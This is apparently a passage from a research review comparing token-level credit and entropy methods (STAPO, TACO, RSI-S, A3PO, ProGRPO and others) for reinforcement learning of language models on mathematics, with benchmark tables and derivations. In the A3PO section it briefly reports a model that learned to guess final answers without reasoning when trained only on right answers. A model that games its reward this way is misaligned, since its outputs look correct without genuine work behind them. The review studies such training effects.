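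The filter doesn't take meaning into account. In one sample answer, it kept "Then" and "Wait" but discarded the ordinary words "We", "also" and "that". The threshold κ was set at 2% of the leading token's probability, while exploratory words averaged only a little over 1%, so the filter discards many of their appearances and protects only the likelier ones. Results were nevertheless similar with κ at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03.

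### Noise that earns a reward

Lp-Reg's penalty applies only in wrong answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite case, in which GRPO rewards noise tokens because they appear in right answers. The paper calls this positive-credit contamination.

A test of whether the pattern persists during training used Claude Opus 5.5 to mark local errors in rollouts with positive advantages. The rollouts came from checkpoints during the first 50 GRPO updates of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the marked errors contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens per checkpoint.

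These counts show that GRPO keeps rewarding errors, but they aren't an error rate, because they aren't divided by the total number of tokens. They also include every token in a marked passage, whatever its probability. Once a model has written a wrong symbol, the tokens that complete the mistake may be quite likely, so the counts don't show that most rewarded errors are low-probability tokens.

In one badly contaminated rollout, Qwen3-4B-Base was solving a geometry problem when it produced a broken table, corrupted formulas, Korean text, the word "Daisy" and a remark addressed to a user. It then restated the problem and reached the correct answer, 100. Every token, including the noise, received an advantage of +2.65, the value for a group in which only one of eight rollouts succeeds. Training most needs to preserve alternatives from rare successes on hard problems, but noise in those rollouts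 also receives the largest reward.

The large gradients of rare tokens make this worse, because they let such tokens dominate updates, as Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*. For a single fresh sample, the size of the push on all the logits together is

|A| × √(1 − 2p + C),

where C is again the sum of the squared probabilities. A token of a given probability therefore produces a larger push when the model is confident.

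Lou and colleagues also tested shared credit, where every step receives the reward for the whole sequence, in an artificial task with 100,000 possible actions at each step. Training worked better when each step received its own reward, and the gap grew with longer sequences, fewer good actions and smaller groups. This supports giving separate credit to each token, but the task supplied the correct reward for every step, and a token's probability can only approximate that reward.

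### Rare tokens in confident contexts

In *STAPO*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) first tried to remove this noise using probability alone. They excluded all low-probability tokens in correct answers from the update, and entropy collapsed. When they excluded no tokens, entropy stayed high late in training and accuracy suffered. Reinforcing low-probability tokens tends to raise entropy, so excluding all of them also removed an effect that kept alternatives available.

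The final method, STAPO, also accounts for how confident the model was. Among tokens in right answers with probabilities below 0.002, it leaves out of the update the 75% whose positions had the lowest entropy. After a short warm-up, this removed fewer than one in ten thousand tokens.

A rare token at an uncertain position may be one of many legitimate choices, while a rare token at a confident position goes against a strong prediction. The tokens Liu and colleagues found in the two groups support this. Common tokens in confident contexts included digits, dollar signs and "x", while those in uncertain contexts included "Let", "So" and "Wait".

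Their ablation on Qwen3-1.7B-Base is consistent with this. Masking rare tokens at low-entropy positions gave the best accuracy, masking them at high-entropy positions gave much worse results, and random masking fell in between. The gradient formula explains only a small part of this difference. For a token at 0.001, the push is about a third larger when C is 0.96 than when C is 0.1. The larger cause is probably that rare tokens are wrong more often when the model is confident.

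STAPO still can't separate errors from harmless variations. Liu and colleagues give examples of the tokens they consider spurious:

| Token the model wrote | Its probability | Likeliest token | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minus sign in "6901 = 67 × 103 − 1" | 0.02% | The end of the formula (99.5%) | The equation is false |
| "broken", for edges removed from a graph | 0.05% | "removed" (85.5%) | The wording is unusual |
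| "between", for candies divided between 21 people | 0.07% | "among" (64.6%) | Nothing that affects the mathematics |
| "3" directly after a plus sign | 0.07% | A space (99.9%) | The spacing is unusual |

The minus sign is an arithmetic error, but "between" is acceptable English. Withholding a reward from both tokens may still stabilise training, but that wouldn't show that the model's rarest tokens are its worst reasoning mistakes.

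STAPO's accuracy gains also depend on how the finished model generates answers. Liu and colleagues tested each model by sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1, and again at temperature 0.7 using only the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. The second setting removes much of the tail. One of the baselines, JustRL, is a simple GRPO recipe with a looser upper clipping limit.

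| Qwen3-14B-Base, average of six mathematics benchmarks | Full distribution | Much of the tail removed |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.5% | 60.5% |
| JustRL | 55.7% | 66.7% |
| STAPO | 67.8% | 67.8% |

With the tail removed, STAPO's lead over JustRL shrank from 12.0 points to 1.1. Most of JustRL's disadvantage on this model therefore came from unlikely tokens sampled during testing, which better decoding could avoid. On the 8B model, the lead shrank from 10.3 points to 3.8. STAPO kept more of its lead over GRPO, which was 7.3 points for the 14B model in the second setting.

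### A threshold that moves with entropy

Tail-Aware Credit Calibration (TACO), the method that Lou and colleagues propose, combines probability and entropy in one score. It reduces the reward for suspicious tokens instead of excluding them. The score compares the sampled token's log-probability with the log-probability that the policy would expect to see at that position:

r = average over possible tokens v of log(α × p_v / p).

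Here p is the sampled token's probability and α is a constant, set to 0.01. The average of log p_v under the policy is −H, so the formula simplifies to

r = log α − H − log p.

TACO flags a token when r is positive, which happens when

p < α × e^(−H).

The threshold is 0.0090 at an entropy of 0.1 nats and 0.0014 at 2 nats, so a token with a probability of 0.005 is suspicious in the first context and acceptable in the second. Since entropy can't be negative, the threshold never exceeds α, so TACO never flags a token with a probability of 1% or more.

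TACO multiplies the advantage of flagged tokens in right answers by 1 − λ(1 − e^(−r)), with λ set to 0.9. Here e^(−r) is the token's probability divided by the threshold, so a token just below the threshold keeps almost all of its advantage, and the rarest tokens keep about a tenth. Tokens in wrong answers keep their full penalties.

| Token probability | Share of reward kept at 0.1 nats | Share of reward kept at 2 nats |
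|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 20% | 77% |
| 0.0001 | 11% | 17% |

Lou and colleagues tested TACO on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science. The averages come from three training runs for each method. Their version of GRPO already used a looser upper clipping limit.

| Model | GRPO | STAPO | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.6% | 29.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.6% | 41.6% | 43.8% |
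| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.1% | 44.9% | 46.3% |
| Olmo-3-1025-7B | 44.0% | Not reported | 46.6% |

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, TACO also beat GTPO (28.8%) and training only on the highest-entropy tokens (28.7%). The comparison with STAPO is less certain because Lou and colleagues report a token-selection setting of 20%, while Liu and colleagues used 75%.

TACO also remained stable for longer. When Lou and colleagues trained the two Qwen3 models for twice as long, GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 leveled off and then fell, while TACO's continued to rise. This required reducing the reward for only about 1.9% of tokens with positive advantages, on average.

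The ablations on Qwen3-1.7B-Base are the most direct test of whether probability is enough:

| Rule for reducing rewards | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probability and entropy together (TACO) | 31.7% |
| Probability alone | 29.8% |
| Entropy alone | 28.5% |
| Random tokens, at the same rate and strength | 27.0% |
| TACO's flagged tokens, with their reward cut to zero | 29.1% |

Selecting tokens by probability alone worked better than selecting them by entropy alone or at random, so probability carries some information. Combining it with entropy added nearly two points. Cutting the flagged tokens' reward to zero lowered performance by 2.6 points, which suggests that some of them were useful. Lou and colleagues also found that raising α to 0.1 hurt performance early in training. That setting can flag tokens with probabilities of up to 10%, but it also reduces the reward more sharply for those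 below 1%, so the result doesn't show which change hurt performance.

### How much do these methods disagree?

Lp-Reg protects rare tokens while TACO and STAPO suppress them, but the methods largely agree about the far tail. Entropy H is the average of −log p, and the leading token has the smallest −log p, so e^(−H) cannot exceed the leading token's probability. TACO's threshold is therefore at most 1% of that probability, while Lp-Reg's is 2%. At the published settings, Lp-Reg would classify as noise every token that TACO flags, and also every token that STAPO masks as long as the leading token's probability is above 0.1.

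The methods also act on different rollouts. Lp-Reg limits the penalties on rare tokens in wrong answers, and the other two limit the rewards in right answers. Their rules would allow someone to use Lp-Reg and TACO together.

Pang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models*, provide separate evidence that correct answers rarely require very unlikely tokens. They sampled answers from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and kept the correct ones. On the mathematics and coding problems, every token in those answers was among the model's eight most likely choices at its position. For Qwen3-8B, about 98% to 99% were among the top two.

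But a high-ranked token can still be improbable, since even the second-ranked token can have a probability well below 1% where the model is confident. The false minus sign in "6901 = 67 × 103 − 1" was the fourth most likely token, so a rule that kept the top eight would have allowed it. The mathematics problems were grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and harder problems might require less obvious steps. In reference solutions that the models hadn't written, 2% to 3% of the mathematics tokens fell outside the top eight.

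High probability doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade the reasoning in answers from nine models, then compared the grades with each model's confidence, measured as the average probability of the least likely tokens in an answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning score rose from 85.7 among the most confident half of its answers to 88.5 among the most confident tenth. For Phi-4-Reasoning, it fell from 81.5 to 69.7, even though 79.3% of the answers in the most confident tenth were correct. The link between confidence and reasoning quality can therefore reverse from one model to another, although these scores describe whole answers and don't test individual tokens.

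TACO and STAPO act only on tokens with probability below 0.01, and Lp-Reg acts on the rarest tokens in a batch. Their success doesn't show that a token at 0.4 is more useful than one at 0.9 or 0.03.

### What a fixed band would miss and what it would pay

A bonus restricted to a fixed probability band from 0.2 to 0.8 would exclude very unlikely tokens, which is its clearest advantage. It would not reward the false minus sign, "Daisy" (if the word was as unlikely as it looks), or any other token that TACO flags. A p(1−p) bonus would give such tokens less than 0.01.

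The band would also miss "Wait" at 0.03, the kind of alternative the bonus is supposed to preserve. Under GRPO, the exploratory words' average probability rises to 0.91, so many of them become too high for the band. Rewarding them by then would be of little use, because "wait" has become a routine continuation instead of a real choice.

Relatively few sampled tokens have medium probabilities. During much of GRPO training on Qwen3-14B-Base, the least likely 1% of sampled tokens all had probabilities below 0.1, while the cut-off for the least likely 5% reached as high as 0.5. When it did, only about 4% of sampled tokens would have had probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5. Whether a medium-probability bonus rewards useful alternatives or noise depends largely on what those tokens are.

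Many medium-probability tokens are probably choices of wording or format. Liu and colleagues list the model's most likely continuations at several positions, and the table shows the two bonuses for some of these continuations.

| Text so far | Continuation | p | p(1−p) | Band from 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is a Python" | "code" | 0.519 | 0.250 | 1 |
| "Here is a Python" | "program" | 0.315 | 0.216 | 1 |
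| Candies "are divided" | "among" | 0.646 | 0.229 | 1 |
| Candies "are divided" | "by" | 0.238 | 0.181 | 1 |
| A wrong answer, just before the model repeats it | "Wait" | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0 |

Choosing "program" instead of "code" doesn't change how the model solves the problem, yet the p(1−p) bonus for "program" is more than seven times the bonus for "Wait". Varied wording may or may not lead to different solutions, but a bonus based only on p can't favour tokens that change the approach over tokens that change only the wording.

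Entropy has the same weakness, because an uncertain position can be a fork in the reasoning or a choice between two ways of writing a multiplication sign. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, the tokens at the highest-entropy positions were mostly "times", "sqrt" and line breaks. This seems to conflict with *HTPO*, which describes high-entropy positions as forks, and with Liu and colleagues, who found "Let", "So" and "Wait" at uncertain positions. But Liu and colleagues looked only at rare tokens, while the first paper also counted likely ones.

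The band would also reward plausible mistakes. If a model chooses the wrong formula 40% of the time, that formula gets the full bonus whenever the model writes it. Rewards for correct answers would usually discourage the mistake, but not if the model later corrected it or reached the right answer by luck. TACO wouldn't help, because it ignores tokens with a probability above 1%.

Lowering the band's bottom limit to 0.02 would include "Wait", which had a probability of 0.030, but also "script" as a continuation of "Here is a Python", which had a probability of 0.033. No function of p alone can treat these two tokens very differently without an arbitrary jump between those values. A rule that measures rarity relative to entropy would do worse in this case. It would rate "Wait" as more likely to be noise than "script", because the entropy is about 0.13 nats where the model might write "Wait"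 and at least 1.1 nats where it might write "script".

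## What happens when training favours the middle of the range?

In the closest published test of the idea, Lv and colleagues trained three models only on tokens inside a fixed probability band, such as 0.2 to 0.8, and every run scored below plain GRPO. Several related methods improved on GRPO or its variant DAPO, but none of them rewards a token most when its probability is near the middle. One shifts the band as entropy changes, another treats right and wrong answers differently, and a third favours low confidence throughout.

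### Two recipes that seem to conflict

One well-known method trains a model only at positions where it is uncertain about the next token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy at more than a million positions in answers from Qwen3-8B. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions and above 0.672 nats at a fifth of them. A choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 has almost exactly 0.672 nats of entropy. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "since" had the highest average entropy, while word endings and fragments of code or formulas had the lowest.

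In each batch, Wang and colleagues update the model using only the 20% of token positions with the highest entropy, regardless of which token the model drew there. They added this filter to DAPO, used about 17,000 mathematics problems for training, and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
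| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.7% | 54.2% | +37% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 61.4% | 64.4% | +61% |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 66.6% | 70.7% | +24% |

Training on the other 80% instead sharply reduced the 8B model's accuracy. The exact share of tokens mattered less. The 8B model did about equally well with 10%, 20% or 50%, and the two larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%. The 32B model also kept its lead on LiveCodeBench, although it was trained on maths problems. The filter also did better on Llama-3.1-8B, but both runs scored so low on AIME 2024 that Wang and colleagues call the result less convincing.

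Yang and colleagues limit the influence of the rare tokens that often appear at such positions, because their large gradients disturb the probabilities of other tokens. In one test, updating only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of likely tokens more than updating those likely tokens directly. Rewarding a token is meant to make it more probable, but after an ordinary update, this had happened to slightly fewer than half of the rewarded tokens with probabilities above 0.75.

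Their main remedy is a weight, which multiplies each token's advantage by

αp + 1 − α.

With α at 0.3, a token with probability 0.01 keeps 70% of its advantage, one at 0.5 keeps 85% and one at 0.99 keeps nearly all of it. A second remedy, Lopti, first updates the model on tokens with probabilities up to 0.5, then on the rest, which takes more compute. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order, training did worse than GRPO and collapsed after the fourth pass through the data.

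On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the weight improved a 3B model's performance by 35.9% relative to GRPO, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. With Qwen2.5-7B, the weight raised average scores from 39.0% to 40.0% on one training set and from 39.8% to 41.1% on another. With rare tokens damped, the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose, from 28.9% to 35.6% with the first training set and from 32.2% to 33.3% with the second.

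The recipes conflict less than they seem to, because entropy is measured over all the possible tokens at a position, and probability only for the token drawn. Both recipes reduce the influence of a rare token at a confident position, such as the false minus sign that STAPO masks. They differ on rare tokens at uncertain positions, which the entropy filter keeps in full, and on near-certain tokens, which it drops. Yang and colleagues found that masking high-probability tokens made GRPO much worse on the puzzles. The entropy filter avoids part of this harm because it still trains on likely tokens at uncertain positions, such as the 0.6 token in a 0.6/0.4 choice. The number of updates per batch may also matter, since clipping removes more rare tokens with more updates.

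Neither recipe singles out medium probabilities. At a position with entropy H, the geometric mean of the sampled tokens' probabilities is e^(−H), or 0.51 at the filter's cut-off of 0.672 nats. The filter therefore keeps many medium-probability tokens, but also any rare token drawn at the same positions. Under Yang and colleagues' weight, the push on a drawn token's own logit is proportional to

(1 − p)(αp + 1 − α).

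At α = 1, the push is p(1−p). But the curve peaks between 0 and 1 only if α is above 0.5, and the recommended values are 0.2 to 0.3 for the puzzles and 0.1 for mathematics. At α = 0.3, a token with probability 0.01 still gets a push of 0.70, against 0.43 for one with probability 0.5. On the puzzles, values of α outside the recommended range could do worse than GRPO, so the evidence supports mildly damping rare tokens, but not a peak in the middle.

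### An interval that moves with entropy

Lv and colleagues set out to reconcile these two recipes. Their moving probability band rests on a measure that they call the Relative Surprisal Index:

RSI = 1 + (log p)/H.

The average of log p under the policy is −H, so the index averages zero at every position. A token scores zero if it is exactly as surprising as the policy would expect, close to 1 if it is hardly surprising at all, and below zero if it is more surprising than expected. With a as the lower limit on the index and b as the upper one, their filter, RSI-S, keeps tokens in this probability band:

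e^((a−1)H) ≤ p ≤ e^((b−1)H).

In the main experiments, a was −6 for every model, and b was 0.95 for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.9 for 3 billion and 0.8 for 7 billion. The 7B model's probability limits vary widely between positions.

| Entropy at the position | Lowest probability kept | Highest probability kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 0.87 | 0.996 |
| 0.10 nats | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.67 nats | 0.009 | 0.87 |
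| 2.00 nats | 0.0000008 | 0.67 |

The filter's interval contains only likely tokens when the model is confident and includes almost the whole tail when the model is very uncertain, so it hardly targets the middle of the range. When there are only two tokens to choose from, the filter drops the less likely one if its probability is about 0.10 or lower.

The earlier comparison of "Wait" and "script" shows the drawback. Where "Wait" had a probability of 0.03, the lower limit would be about 0.39, so the filter would drop it but keep "script", which had almost the same probability. Dropping "Wait" means it isn't penalised when the answer fails. But it also isn't rewarded when it helps turn a failing answer into a correct one, and training can still lower its probability by reinforcing the most probable token.

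Lv and colleagues justify the index by calculating the effect of a small increase in the drawn token's logit. The increase shrinks the token's gradient by a fraction proportional to p and the entropy by a fraction proportional to p × RSI, so the index is the second fraction divided by the first. The index is positive when the increase lowers entropy, which happens when p is above the same e^(−H) threshold as before. This again applies only to changes in a single logit. The calculation explains what the index measures, but only the experiments can support the claim that tokens with moderate values are the best ones to learn from.

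### Fixed bands did worse than no band

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on the same 17,000 problems that Wang and colleagues used, with 16 rollouts per prompt and eight updates per batch. They tested the models on three years each of the AIME and AMC competitions, sampling 32 answers per problem. Every alternative to GRPO in the table is a filter except Yang and colleagues' method.

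| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all tokens | 12.15% | 18.53% | 29.05% |
| Top 20% by entropy | 11.64% | 17.86% | 29.88% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 11.83% | 18.32% | 28.87% |
| RSI-S | 14.25% | 21.83% | 31.24% |
| RSI-S without its upper limit | 12.64% | 19.14% | 28.93% |
| RSI-S without its lower limit | 11.81% | 18.45% | 29.17% |
| Band from 0.1 to 0.9 | 11.35% | 16.16% | 26.14% |
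| Band from 0.2 to 0.8 | 11.44% | 15.84% | 24.16% |
| Band from 0.3 to 0.7 | 11.05% | 15.99% | 24.56% |

The fixed bands are the most direct evidence on medium-probability tokens, and they lowered scores by between 0.7 and 4.9 points. Narrowing the band made little difference to the smaller models, so most of the harm there came from dropping tokens with probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9. RSI-S keeps many tokens of both kinds. At an entropy of 0.10 nats it can keep a token with probability 0.97, and at 2 nats it keeps one with probability 0.01. The comparison doesn't show whether dropping the low- or high-probability tokens matters more. It also lacks a control that drops the same number of tokens at random, so part of the decline could come from learning from too few tokens.

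RSI-S needs both of its limits. Removing either one brought accuracy back to within about 0.6 points of GRPO. This also makes it unlikely that the gain comes from RSI-S averaging the training signal over the kept tokens only, which gives each of them more weight than it would have in GRPO. The version with only the upper limit also drops the many near-certain tokens, so if the extra weight were the cause, that version should have gained too.

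The gains of 2.1, 3.3 and 2.2 points are probably somewhat inflated, because Lv and colleagues tried three values of b for each model on the same benchmarks and used the best one for the main comparison. Averaged over the three values, the gains are 1.0, 1.7 and 1.1 points. They interpret the best values as evidence that larger models need a lower upper limit. But the 7B model scored 31.24% with b at 0.8, 29.13% at 0.9 and 30.11% at 0.95. This uneven pattern could easily be noise, since the runs used a single random seed. In the method's favour, none of the nine settings scored below GRPO.

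The improvement was 3.8 to 6.0 points on AMC but less than one point on the harder AIME problems. The scores are averages over the 32 answers, so without pass@32 we can't tell whether RSI-S preserved alternative solutions or just made the usual ones more reliable. RSI-S's answers were 10% to 23% shorter than GRPO's, whereas the entropy filter lengthened answers in Wang and colleagues' runs.

### Selecting unusual positions

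*Beyond Entropy* also starts from the danger of training on either extreme, in this case reinforcing only peaks or only valleys. Its filter, Independent Combinatorial Tokens (ICT), is meant to select tokens at the boundary between the two.

ICT compares the model's next-token distribution at each position with its average distribution over the whole answer, and trains on the 10% of tokens whose distributions differ most from that average. It measures the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69.

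A token can score high without being near the boundary. If a model is certain of a word whose average probability over the answer is 0.001, that position scores 0.69. An even choice between two common words, each with an average probability of 0.02, is a real fork but scores only 0.61. ICT therefore selects unusual contexts, some of which may be forks, and a medium-probability bonus would often reward different tokens.

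On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, *Beyond Entropy* reports average pass@4 improvements of 4.4% over GRPO, 5.0% over the top-20% entropy filter and 4.4% over STAPO. The seven benchmarks include mathematics and commonsense questions. Pass@4 is more relevant here than single-attempt accuracy, but four attempts will usually miss a solution that a model finds only once in fifty.

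### Different weights for right and wrong answers

RSI-S and ICT apply the same selection rule whether an answer succeeded or failed. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) treated right and wrong answers separately. They multiplied the advantages of selected tokens by 5 or by 0.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked entropy. Giving more weight to unlikely tokens in right answers raised entropy, as did giving more weight to likely tokens in wrong answers. The other two combinations lowered it. All four results, observed over whole training runs, match what the calculation for peaks and valleys predicts.

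Their method, A3PO, gives extra weight to the two combinations that raise entropy. It starts by doubling the advantage for the least likely 20% of tokens in right answers and the most likely 20% in wrong ones. In the example with two right answers out of eight, the advantage changes from +1.73 to +3.46 for the first group and from −0.58 to −1.16 for the second. The extra weight shrinks at every step and is gone after 200 steps.

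The least likely tokens in a sample can still have fairly high probabilities. In GRPO runs on Qwen3-14B-Base, the cut-off for the least likely 5% of sampled tokens rose as high as 0.5. If Tang and colleagues' models were similar, the least likely 20% would include every token below 0.5 and some well above it. A3PO would then double the reward for nearly all medium-probability tokens in right answers, which is close to the original proposal, but it would also double the reward for very unlikely tokens that are noise.

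A3PO outperformed DAPO on all three models. Average accuracy across three mathematics benchmarks, a science test and a coding test rose from 36.3% with DAPO to 40.4% with A3PO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 44.1% to 48.7% on Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 60.1% to 63.4% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A3PO also beat Lp-Reg by 2.2 to 3.1 points. Tang and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average on the same five benchmarks, which probably inflates all the scores somewhat.

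Their ablation on Qwen3-8B-Base separates the two halves of the weight, using the three mathematics benchmarks:

| Extra weight | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both sets of tokens | 53.2% |
| Only likely tokens in wrong answers | 50.8% |
| Only unlikely tokens in right answers | 50.8% |
| Neither (DAPO) | 48.3% |
| Both, without the gradual reduction | 51.8% |

The two halves contributed about equally. A p(1−p) weight would reproduce some of the benefit in right answers but, as with CDE and GTPO, would work against it in wrong ones. The last row shows that the extra weight can also continue for too long. Tang and colleagues trace this to a slight gap between the token probabilities computed by the software that generates answers and those computed by the software that trains the model. Heavier penalties widened the gap.

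For the conference version of the paper, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 compare the model's answers to 60 AIME problems before and after training. After 100 steps, 38.3% showed a new reasoning path when training used only wrong answers, 20.0% with DAPO and 10.0% when it used only right answers. New paths aren't necessarily good ones, however. Training only on wrong answers eventually made Qwen3-8B-Base write garbled text, while training only on right answers taught it to guess the result without any reasoning.

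### Favouring less confident answers

ProGRPO, the method that Li, Goncharova and colleagues (2026) propose in *Back to Basics*, is closer to a bonus in form, because it adds a term to the advantage instead of multiplying it. The term depends on the whole answer. ProGRPO takes roughly the 20% of tokens about which the model was least certain and computes the geometric mean of their probabilities. This is the model's confidence in the answer, and the same calculation on the prompt gives its confidence in the prompt. The new advantage is

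A + α × (confidence in the prompt − confidence in the answer),

with α set to 0.3. Suppose confidence in the prompt is 0.2 and two right answers have confidences of 0.3 and 0.6. Their advantages change from +1.73 to +1.70 and +1.61, so training reinforces the less confident answer slightly more. For wrong answers with the same confidences, −0.58 becomes −0.61 and −0.70.

The prompt's confidence is the same for every answer in the group, so it should have no effect in expectation, like any constant added to all the bonuses. The remaining term depends on the answer's confidence and falls steadily as that confidence rises. An answer whose least certain tokens average 0.1 gets a larger bonus than one whose least certain tokens average 0.4, so ProGRPO has no peak in the middle and resembles the surprisal bonus in CDE. Unlike surprisal, the term is bounded, and its values for two answers to the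 same prompt can't differ by more than 0.3. ProGRPO also adds the term after normalisation and, according to the published pseudocode, switches it off when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. A tiny difference in confidence therefore can't become an advantage of ±1.

On average across six mathematics benchmarks, ProGRPO's gains over GRPO were larger in pass@32 than in pass@1 for the two Qwen2.5 models, but larger in pass@1 for the smaller DeepSeek model.

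| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, ProGRPO | Pass@32, before training | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, ProGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 43.3% | 57.1% | 54.7% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.9% | 52.7% | 62.9% | 63.1% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 49.4% | 58.3% | 77.3% | 76.1% | 78.3% |

ProGRPO raised pass@32 above its starting level on all three models, whereas GRPO lowered it on two of them. This is better evidence of useful variety than a rise in average accuracy alone. In code generation, a 7B model reached a rating of 1,422 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, with ProGRPO, compared with 1,243 with GRPO.

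With the new term, entropy fell at first, then rose and levelled off, while GRPO's entropy collapsed. Li and colleagues suggest that the model first learns a few correct answers and becomes more certain, and that the term starts to spread probability among correct answers once groups contain several of them.

The size of the term mattered a great deal. On Qwen2.5-7B, raising α from 0.3 to 0.7 cut pass@32 from 68.5% to 59.8%, and at 1.0 it was 56.2%, only slightly above GRPO. The KL-Cov baseline was also weak. It averaged 27.8% at pass@1, almost ten points below GRPO, although Cui and colleagues had found that it improved a model of the same size. Li and colleagues report occasional instability in these runs. ProGRPO's lead over KL-Cov is therefore weak evidence for the method, though this doesn't affect its lead over plain GRPO.

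### The same curve in supervised training

The p(1−p) curve also appears in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers that someone else has written. For each token in the reference answer, ordinary fine-tuning pushes the token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p. Dynamic Fine-Tuning multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, treated as a constant in the gradient, so the push becomes proportional to p(1−p). This weight is equivalent to Yang and colleagues' with α at 1 and an advantage of +1 for every token.

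The push is largest for a reference token with a probability of 0.5. A token with a probability of 0.001 gets a push of about 0.001 instead of 0.999, so the model hardly learns from text to which it gives a very low probability. This is useful if the token is a typo but harmful if it carries the new knowledge the training was meant to teach.

However, a push that peaks in the middle doesn't preserve alternatives. Suppose the reference answers continue a given text with one token in a share d_i of cases and with others in the rest. The expected pushes on that token's logit are

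Ordinary fine-tuning: d_i − p_i

With the weight: p_i (d_i − Σ d_j p_j).

Ordinary fine-tuning stops changing the model once its probabilities match the shares in the data. The weighted version has the same form as the expected push from a detached bonus, with the share d_i as the bonus, so it keeps favouring the most common continuation. If the data are split 60/40 between two continuations and the model already matches them, the weighted version still pushes the more common one's logit by +0.048 and the other's by −0.048. Continued training drives the less common continuation's probability towards zero. In practice, few long passages occur twice in a training set, so the effect depends on how the model generalises between similar contexts.

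### How well do the gains carry over?

The gain from the top-20% entropy filter is one of the few that can be checked, because several groups used the filter as a baseline. The table gives each group's average accuracy on its own benchmarks, without and with the filter.

| Who ran the comparison | Model | Without | With | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.7% | 54.2% | +0.5 |
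| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 61.4% | 64.4% | +3.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B-Base | 66.6% | 70.7% | +4.1 |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.1% | 45.1% | +1.0 |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.3% | 37.7% | +1.4 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5% | 17.9% | −0.7 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.1% | 29.9% | +0.8 |
| Lou and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.6% | 28.7% | +0.1 |
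| *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* | Qwen3-14B-Base | 57.4% | 57.5% | +0.1 |

The filter raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score by three points in one paper and by a tenth of a point in another. The model was updated 16 times per batch in the first paper and once in the second, so clipping may explain some of the difference. Model size probably matters too, since the filter did little for models below 8B. The groups that proposed RSI-S, ICT and A3PO tested them mostly on models of 8B or less, and nobody has run similar outside comparisons of these methods.

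Most of the evidence also comes from mathematics. The exceptions are Yang and colleagues' logic puzzles and Li and colleagues' coding runs. The other coding, science and commonsense scores come from models trained on mathematics or from a broader set of test questions.

The fixed-band result is also only a partial test of an added bonus. A filter removes every token outside the band from training, including near-certain tokens that GRPO seems to need. An added p(1−p) bonus would keep GRPO's signal for those tokens and change it only for medium-probability tokens, so it could avoid the damage that the fixed bands caused. But the gains from RSI-S aren't evidence for such a bonus, because RSI-S gives no extra reward to the tokens it keeps and penalises them in full when the answer is wrong.

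## When does added randomness cause collapse?

Added randomness is most dangerous when training already raises entropy, as it does in some set-ups with loose clipping. In other set-ups, ordinary training drives entropy towards zero, and a little extra randomness helps. Because the same bonus could help one run and ruin another, several recent methods measure entropy during training and adjust their strength or direction accordingly.

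### Training on one type of token at a time

Reinforcing or penalising a token has opposite effects on entropy depending on whether the token is a peak or a valley, which gives the four cases described earlier. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* isolates each case by training SmolLM3-3B on mathematics problems from NuminaMath-LEAN with all tokens outside that case masked.

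| Tokens used for training | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks in right answers | Fell | Stable, but soon leveled off |
| Valleys in right answers | Rose | Collapsed quickly |
| Peaks in wrong answers | Rose | Collapsed quickly |
| Valleys in wrong answers | Fell | Often improved early, then collapsed |

In the two runs where entropy rose, the model's text drifted towards random continuations. The run that only penalised valleys instead collapsed into confident text that was repetitive or generic. Penalising an unlikely token helps if the token is noise, but at an uncertain position it also removes alternatives. Qwen3-4B showed the same entropy trends, although its run on valleys in wrong answers didn't collapse right away.

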